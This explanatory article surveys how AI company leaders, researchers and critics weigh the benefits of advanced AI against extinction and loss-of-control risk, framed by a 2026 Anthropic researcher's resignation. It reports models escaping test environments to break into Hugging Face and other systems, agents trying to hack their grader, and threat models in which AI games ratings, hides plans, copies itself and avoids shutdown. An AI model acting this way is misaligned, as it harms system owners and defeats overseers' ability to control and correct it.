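# Hoping for the best and preparing for the worst with advanced AI: what technology leaders, researchers and the public think

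## What is being hoped for, and what is being prepared for?

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to cure diseases, enrich whole countries and speed up science, and many of them also think it could kill everyone. Researchers have argued for more than a decade, mostly among themselves, about how to reconcile these two views. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning about the technology they were building. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026.

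### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) quoted the passage that alarmed readers most, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

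Coxon's complaint about the companies was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

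The story grew when others at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, agreed in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN he agreed with Coxon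 much more than he disagreed.

Some sceptics suspected a sales pitch, because warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from a possible stock market listing. Coxon himself had little to gain from a listing. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. It is harder to tell how much he was in a position to know. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. But his *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) credits Coxon with casting light on what people at the two companies think, while warning that parts of the thread were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. The episode seems to be good evidence that senior staff hold these fears, but much weaker evidence that the fears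 are correct.

The size of the audience does not settle the matter either. Jan Leike's very similar message when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes part of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres by the time of the later message. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible merely because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true.

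### What the words mean

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and changing the definition can move a forecast of when AGI will arrive by years. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Coxon and Hubinger were writing about superintelligence, not the chatbots of 2026.

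Many researchers expect the step from one to the other to come through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Human researchers now set, or at least help set, the pace of that work. If they no longer limited it, several years of progress might fit into one, and the people who check each new system would have far less time to do so.

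*Extinction* is the death of every human being. In *disempowerment*, humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so it includes permanent disempowerment. A war or plague that killed hundreds of millions of people would fall outside all three terms, provided the survivors could rebuild. Speakers often fail to distinguish these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people who give a figure for "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

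Researchers generally sort the ways AI could cause disaster into two groups. *Misuse* means people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Loss of control* means AI systems act against human wishes in a way that people can no longer correct.

### The hopes

The case for optimism starts from an observation in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". If intelligence produced vaccines, fertiliser and the electric motor, a cheap and plentiful supply of it should produce more inventions like them. The signatories thought the eradication of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable".

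Developing a new drug begins with a long search for the process in the body that drives an illness, then for a molecule that changes it, then for the patients most likely to benefit. An AI system that had absorbed the whole research literature could propose and rank candidates for each step, and a company could run thousands of copies at once. Trials would remain slow, since it takes months or years to see whether a treatment works in people, but fewer would fail if the candidates were better. The hope for economic growth rests on similar reasoning. Skilled labour is scarce because it takes two decades to raise and educate a person, whereas a company can copy a trained model as fast as it can buy computers.

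By late 2026 some of this had begun to happen. Nolan mentions that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, says that leading companies believe they might be close to automating AI research. In a comment published with it, the computer scientist Dawn Song reported that AI agents could now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. A computer can often check an answer in mathematics or software at once, but medical treatments have to be tested on patients, so progress may not carry over to medicine at the same speed.

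Song's example also shows why hope and fear are hard to separate. An agent that finds a flaw in a hospital's software helps whoever runs it, whether that is the hospital's own engineers or a criminal gang.

### Two paths to disaster

In one possible misuse scenario, a small group wants to start a pandemic. Such groups have mostly lacked the skill, and nobody competent would advise them. A very capable model could explain what the group does not understand and spot its mistakes. The model's developer has trained it to refuse, but the group finds a way around the refusals, or downloads a freely available model and removes its safeguards. The group then releases a disease that spreads faster than governments can produce a vaccine.

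The disease could kill an enormous number of people. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach isolated populations and persist despite every later attempt at treatment or quarantine. Misuse is therefore more likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors than human extinction, although this is less certain if there are several attacks at once or a weapon beyond present knowledge.

People could lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. In one scenario, a company hands most of its AI research to its own AI systems because its rivals are doing so. Each generation helps to train the next, and staff can examine only a small part of the work. During training, people or other programs reward behaviour that appears good. A system that shares its developers' aims earns those rewards, but so does one that has only learned how to get good ratings, and the company may not be able to tell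 the two apart through testing. Later, the company gives the system access to money, computers and laboratories. If the system's aims differ from the company's, avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding its plans would all serve its aims, whatever they are. People notice the problem only after they can no longer switch the system off.

Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* defends a strong version of this argument, that disaster is likely by default if today's methods of development lead directly to powerful enough systems, even when the developers mean well. The claim assumes that present methods are enough to build such systems and that nobody adds specific countermeasures, and most of the disagreement among experts concerns one of these assumptions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, expects something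 similar. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment they "will permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die". He was predicting disempowerment, with the death of most but not all people as a possible consequence.

Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that models under test had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. One of the targets was the AI company Hugging Face. The developers were testing the models' hacking skills, so the models were doing the kind of task they had been assigned, but on systems where nobody had authorised it. This was a real failure of control, but far from an attempt to seize power. According to Axios, the International AI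 Safety Report of 2026 concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, concealing their actions and resisting shutdown.

### A decade of public warnings

The first widely signed appeal was a 2015 letter that spoke of ending disease and poverty. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, dates it to 11 January. The letter called only for research, so that AI systems would "do what we want them to do", and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Almost anyone could agree to that, and the signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, as well as Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became prominent opponents over whether AI threatens humanity at all.

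The tone had changed by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not. They still looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had and take time to adapt. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) reported that Musk had signed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 31,000 others also signed, but no joint pause followed.

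On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of LeCun, who then worked at Meta.

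The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately short. According to its web page, people found it hard to voice the most severe concerns, and a short text would let them see how many others shared those concerns. The one-sentence statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people who thought extinction was a remote possibility could sign it alongside people who expected it within ten years.

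The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". It distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which it says "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". By the autumn of 2026 it had more than 130,000 signatures. Early supporters ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama. The company executives the institute named were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. It did not name the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, who had all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023.

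In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but might also advance beyond human understanding and control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, in case the world needs them, but did not ask for a halt.

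### Three questions

In public debate, people tend to conflate how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, and what people should do now, and they easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

A statement about likelihood needs a definite event and a date. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, observes that a major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different outcomes, and that evidence for a cyberattack cannot establish the probability of extinction. Several steps separate a dangerous capability from extinction: somebody deploys the system, the safeguards fail, and nobody manages to stop what follows. Multiplying guesses for each step can mislead, because the steps may be linked. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent,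 the chance that all four happen is about 6%. If the first still has a 50% chance but makes each of the others 90% likely when it happens, the chance of all four is about 36%.

Severity matters separately because it changes which preparations help. Stocks of vaccine and food help the survivors of an engineered pandemic, but not after a permanent loss of control over AI, which people would have to prevent because, by definition, they could not reverse it.

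Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one resigned while the other stayed. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never told the public what to do about his warning. According to paddo, Coxon did suggest that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models, but that conclusion does not necessarily follow from his account of the danger. Axios compares the situation to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody would board, and the airline could ground its aircraft. An AI company that stops by itself, however, leaves everyone exposed to the risk from its competitors.

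A halt that bound every company would remove that difficulty, but patients might have to wait longer for cures. Supporters of a prohibition believe ordinary AI tools can deliver most of the hoped-for medicine. If they are right, patients would lose little if superintelligence were forbidden. If the cures depend on superintelligence, each year of delay would also harm people who could have been cured.

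## How do the heads of AI companies combine hope with warning?

Most heads of AI companies hold that the benefits are too large to give up, that the danger depends on how people build the technology, and that their own company will take more care than its rivals would. They disagree about whether each company should choose its own pace. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down. The four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the idea the same week.

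### Dario Amodei, 2024 to 2026

Amodei began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up medical research. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in that time. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

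In January 2026 Amodei turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he worried most about biological weapons but also described vast cyberattacks, swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets, and a worldwide dictatorship with total surveillance. He did not conclude that companies should slow down. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei "affirms his commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

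By June, Amodei's complaint was that governments were too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he also called public concern about AI justified. He described international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies.

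Three months later Amodei wanted a slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, which he thought could exceed people's ability to understand and control it if left unchecked. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

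That forecast extrapolates from one serious incident and several milder ones, including some at Anthropic. It assumes that the agents will get better at hacking faster than other people improve their defences, and that the agents' faults will not shrink. The loss he puts a figure on is economic. The incident is a good reason to take more care with agents, but it provides little evidence about how likely extinction is.

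Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would go on training models but take time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He wants every leading company to give such evaluators roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. He wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. He also wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

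He thinks the pause that the 2023 open letter demanded would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any serious degree. Studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers could now spend an extra year or two studying models that do misbehave. This argument is reasonable for laboratory work but weaker for public deliberation, which he also lists among the uses of extra time, because deliberation did not have to wait for better models.

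On 30 November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describe them as follows:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
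2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government can block a release, and even internal training or use, through a defined procedure.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A company waits for a set period before it uses a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei calls this a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
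5. Capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards) stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security have not kept up.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei wants strict controls on chip exports, blocks on remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

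Anthropic has begun to follow a mild version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it does not use the model for research into making AI more capable. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments and proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has so far accepted a much shorter wait than it recommends for everyone, perhaps because a company that waits alone falls behind.

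Amodei still rejects a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that they can make it very small with the right choices. That confidence is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

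### Others who accept a slower pace

Sam Altman is as hopeful as Amodei. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thinks that with good governance people could then have almost anything else. But in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When asked in October 2025 whether he still thought so, he answered "Yes", according to quotations collected by the campaign group ControlAI.

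In September 2026 Altman named two disasters to avoid: humans losing control of AI, and one person, company or country using it to impose its will on everyone else. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him describing the way between them as a "narrow middle path". It is narrow because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Putting all powerful AI under a single authority leaves fewer systems that can escape, but makes that authority very hard to resist. Nobody dominates if everyone has powerful AI, but there are many more chances for a system to go wrong.

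Altman has held since at least 2023 that society neither can nor should stop the technology permanently, because its benefits are so great. He now says that progress should be slower than it could be, though still rapid, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, an Associated Press survey of the leaders' positions (Huamani, 2026), reports that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements, with common tests and clear rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went a little further, saying that the company would hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary but could not solve the problem alone, according to the summary in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

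Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, can already point to a benefit of AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 he said that AI might help to end disease within about a decade, and that hope is his main reason for building it. The same year he called it "insane" to say there was nothing to worry about, since people do not fully understand the technology and can use it for good or harm. He agrees with the direction of Amodei's plan and has proposed a standards body to test frontier models, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers fund and police themselves. Huamani reports that he expects industry to pay, because the body would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. That funding would make the body dependent on the companies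 it was supposed to restrain.

In 2014 Elon Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own company, xAI, that July, saying he would have paused AI development if he could but that a pause was not realistic. He expects AI and robots to make goods so plentiful that work becomes optional, and he has put the chance of a good outcome at about 80%. Yet in February 2026 he said it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. If that is right, careful development by xAI cannot keep people in control either. Musk has answered that an AI built to be curious about the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy, but this is a guess about what such a system would want. When Amodei's essay appeared, Musk wrote "Dario is right". He would like competitors to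 have a week or two to examine each other's new models, since they understand the technology better than officials do, though they would also have an incentive to delay a rival's product.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, tries to separate the kind of AI he hopes for from the kind he fears. In November 2025 he proposed a "humanist superintelligence" for work such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, with people firmly in control. He said developers must avoid systems that "can endlessly improve and adopt their own purposes". But a system good enough to do original research in medicine may also be good enough to do it in AI, so which kind it is depends partly on what its owners allow. In September 2026 he agreed with the aim of developing advanced AI safely but criticised people who treat models as if they were human, naming Anthropic's Claude. He thinks this makes the safety problem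 worse. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

### The case for speed

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants to give each person their own superintelligence. He acknowledged when he announced this aim in July 2025 that it would raise new safety concerns, but he does not think they require an industrywide slowdown. He says companies that are worried can pause on their own, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He expects customers and legal liability to enforce safety. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, quotes him as saying that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, also sees no need for new laws. He has said that AI companies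 should "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

Customers punish products that ignore instructions, which gives companies a real incentive to make AI do what its users ask. But this may not protect other people, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen also wants an agent that does exactly what he asks. Customers also cannot avoid a fault that the developer's own tests have missed. Liability is limited too, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction. Market forces are therefore likely to work better on frequent, visible faults than on the rare disasters that the other leaders fear.

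The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many technology companies, rejects the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called this idea a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, not a living thing with wants of its own. He looked forward to an endlessly patient tutor for every child and to faster economic growth and scientific progress for everyone. He worried more that China might win the AI race, or that regulation might protect a few large companies from competitors, and he asked governments to let big companies, start-ups and open-source developers build freely. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, describes slowing AI as a decision to let people die whom AI could have saved.

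Amodei also feels the force of Andreessen's moral argument, given how his own father died. They disagree about the chance of disaster. If that chance is practically zero, every month of delay leads to more deaths and brings no benefit. Andreessen's reason for thinking it is zero looks weaker than it did in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not alive and did not need wants in the human sense to do it. Their training had made them pursue a score, and they broke into other people's computers to get it.

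### "Someone else will build it"

Amodei, Altman and Musk have all relied on some version of the same argument for building a technology they fear. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Other developers will build very powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. A careful company at the front makes the outcome safer.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
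4. It stays careful under commercial pressure.

If all four hold, a careful company lowers the total risk by building.

The claim that others will go ahead is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a much weaker one to companies stopping together. The leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over China seldom exceeds a year, according to figures that Parekh takes from Amodei. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, somebody else would probably reach the same point within months. However, Anthropic argues in a policy paper on competition with China that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls, so governments have some influence over how fast rivals can follow. The endorsements of 12 September also suggest that competitors might slow down if others did. But endorsing a plan is easy, Meta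 did not join, and the first reaction in Washington was to call it all a hoax. A White House accord later recommended similar steps.

Whether a careful company makes the outcome safer depends heavily on its influence over other companies. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 18.5%. If a fifth company joins with only a 1% chance, the total rises to about 19.4%, because the other four are as dangerous as before. If the newcomer's example also leads each of the four to cut its risk to 4%, the total falls to about 15.9%. These figures are invented, and they ignore that the newcomer might take business from a careless rival or build tools that defend against other companies' models. But they show why Amodei's case cannot depend on the safety of Claude alone.

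He describes a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company spreads to the rest. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. His account is first-hand, but he has an interest in the claim. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, which fits his account. But Stanton quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. In that case, the race to the top would have to influence every developer, including those that do not care what recruits think.

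Amodei writes that a company can pull others upward with more force when it leads, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The industry's history is awkward for leaders who worry about this acceleration. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk later started xAI. Each founder could argue that the others were not careful enough, and the world may now have more well-funded competitors as a result.

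The premise about commercial pressure is the hardest to check from outside. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But leads are short, and a company three months ahead that left its best model idle for 90 days could lose most of its advantage. His proposed wait would still permit safety work, but the pressure to shorten it would be strong. Amodei appears to share this doubt, since he tells readers not to trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

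Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and opposes building superintelligence at all, considers the case of someone who thinks they can do a dangerous job more safely than the competition. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he writes that he is not certain what is right for such a person, but is certain that they have an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". This seems logically right. If competition forces a careful company to build, its leaders should want an enforceable limit on everybody more than almost anyone else does. Competition gives them a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose a rule that also binds their rivals. Amodei's proposals of November go some way towards such a rule. His remaining objections to a general halt rest on the value of AI's benefits and his belief that people can build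 it safely, so they need a separate defence.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Chief executives deserve the suspicion that greeted Jacob Coxon's resignation more than he did because, unlike him, they have something to sell. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes this case well in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Companies with enormous valuations have to persuade investors that the technology is worth the price. If AI can end civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

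Some evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Altman and Musk gave their warnings before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Zuckerberg and Huang have at least as much to sell, but they play down the danger. AI shares fell in the days around the September warnings. Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so advertisers do not seem to think that warnings of doom attract ordinary customers. Such warnings may still attract investors and ambitious engineers. In July 2015 Altman joked that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime there will be great companies".

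Andreessen made a different accusation, that leaders want regulation that suits them. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban, and cast AI executives who ask for rules as the bootleggers. Some of the proposals do favour those who make them. Limits on distillation and on China's access to chips would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and an industry-funded standards body would give the present leaders a say in the rules. But Amodei's rules would exempt small companies, and his speed limit would most restrict whichever company had the most capable new model, which might well be Anthropic. A useful check on any such proposal is whether its author would still support it without the parts that hurt competitors.

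Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that already exist. Her best evidence is the timing. The warnings came just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Timing alone cannot show that the warnings drew attention away from those harms, and there is some evidence that they do not. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about AI's immediate harms. But those experiments measured public opinion, and Lennard's complaint is also about what powerful people choose to deal with. Several of the proposed remedies,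 such as outside testing and the disclosure of incidents, would help with some present harms but not with others, such as a data centre polluting a town's water.

### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* brought these complaints together on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began to trade. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, and weakens its safety pledges while lobbying for rules that serve it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, as well as the one-sentence warning that Amodei signed in 2023. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, and that the share sale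 had raised over $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

The signatories disagree about AI. Soares signed, and so did Gary Marcus, who does not expect AI to kill everyone by 2030. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the leaders of groups that campaign for a pause. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence about the size of the risk, but the list does show that people with opposing views of AI distrust Anthropic's reputation.

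*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the charges in the center's announcement: Anthropic warned the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promises to pause unilaterally in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge is the most telling because it concerns what the company told two audiences about the same thing. The lobbying charge is harder to judge without the text of each bill, since a company can oppose a bad safety bill in good faith.

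Amodei's essay of 30 November, published twelve days later, answers much of this, though he may not have meant it as a reply. He denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build a safe AI before somebody else builds a dangerous one. He admits to many mistakes but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy as a whole. The proposed speed limit and the delayed training run are also directly relevant to the complaint about self-improvement, but they do not explain why investors were told that the same process was an advantage.

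Outsiders cannot see whether an executive believes his own warning, but it is more credible if it leads the company to give up something that a mere salesman would keep. By that measure, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is some evidence of sincerity, because leads in the AI race last a few months. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so the delay did not appear to hurt it in the market. Investors may have liked the caution, or may not have expected it to last.

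Leaders can also be judged by whether they answer direct questions. According to So8res, when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly meant Anthropic. It would also help if leaders said in advance what would change their minds. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders could hold him to that promise more easily if he named the evidence that would persuade him.

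## Which researchers want to halt, slow down, adapt or carry on, and why?

Researchers disagree about advanced AI even more widely than company heads do. Some want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, while others want developers to slow down and build a different kind of system. A third group would let development continue and focus on society's defences. A fourth thinks human extinction from AI is far-fetched and that the alarm about it does harm. Expertise does not explain these differences. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton now warn of extinction, but LeCun has called the idea ridiculous.

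One of Bengio's own calculations helps to locate the disagreement. When GPT-4 was new, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked experts to put a probability on each of four statements, assuming that regulation stayed as it was:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, somebody will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic task.
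- C: If A is true, somebody will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: If A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect humanity.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With invented values of 50%, 80%, 50% and 90% for A, B, C and D, the risk is 4.5%. If the defences have a 50% chance of working, it rises to 22.5%. People who want a halt think P(D) is near zero for a true superintelligence. Those who want to adapt think society can raise P(D) a good deal. LeCun doubts A for the kind of AI that companies now sell.

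### Halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Nate Soares now runs. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards good scores, whatever aims produce them, and that nobody can yet read the numbers inside a finished model well enough to tell what it is aiming at. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. A trained system might likewise pursue something that only happened to accompany high scores during training. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligence, they argue, could rearrange the world to get more of whatever it pursued.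 Most such arrangements would leave no room for people, who use up resources and might build a rival.

They add that developers would get only one attempt. Tests on weaker systems cannot show for certain how a system will behave once it could win a conflict with humanity. Engineers learned to build bridges partly from bridges that fell down, but nobody could correct an AI system's design after humanity lost such a conflict.

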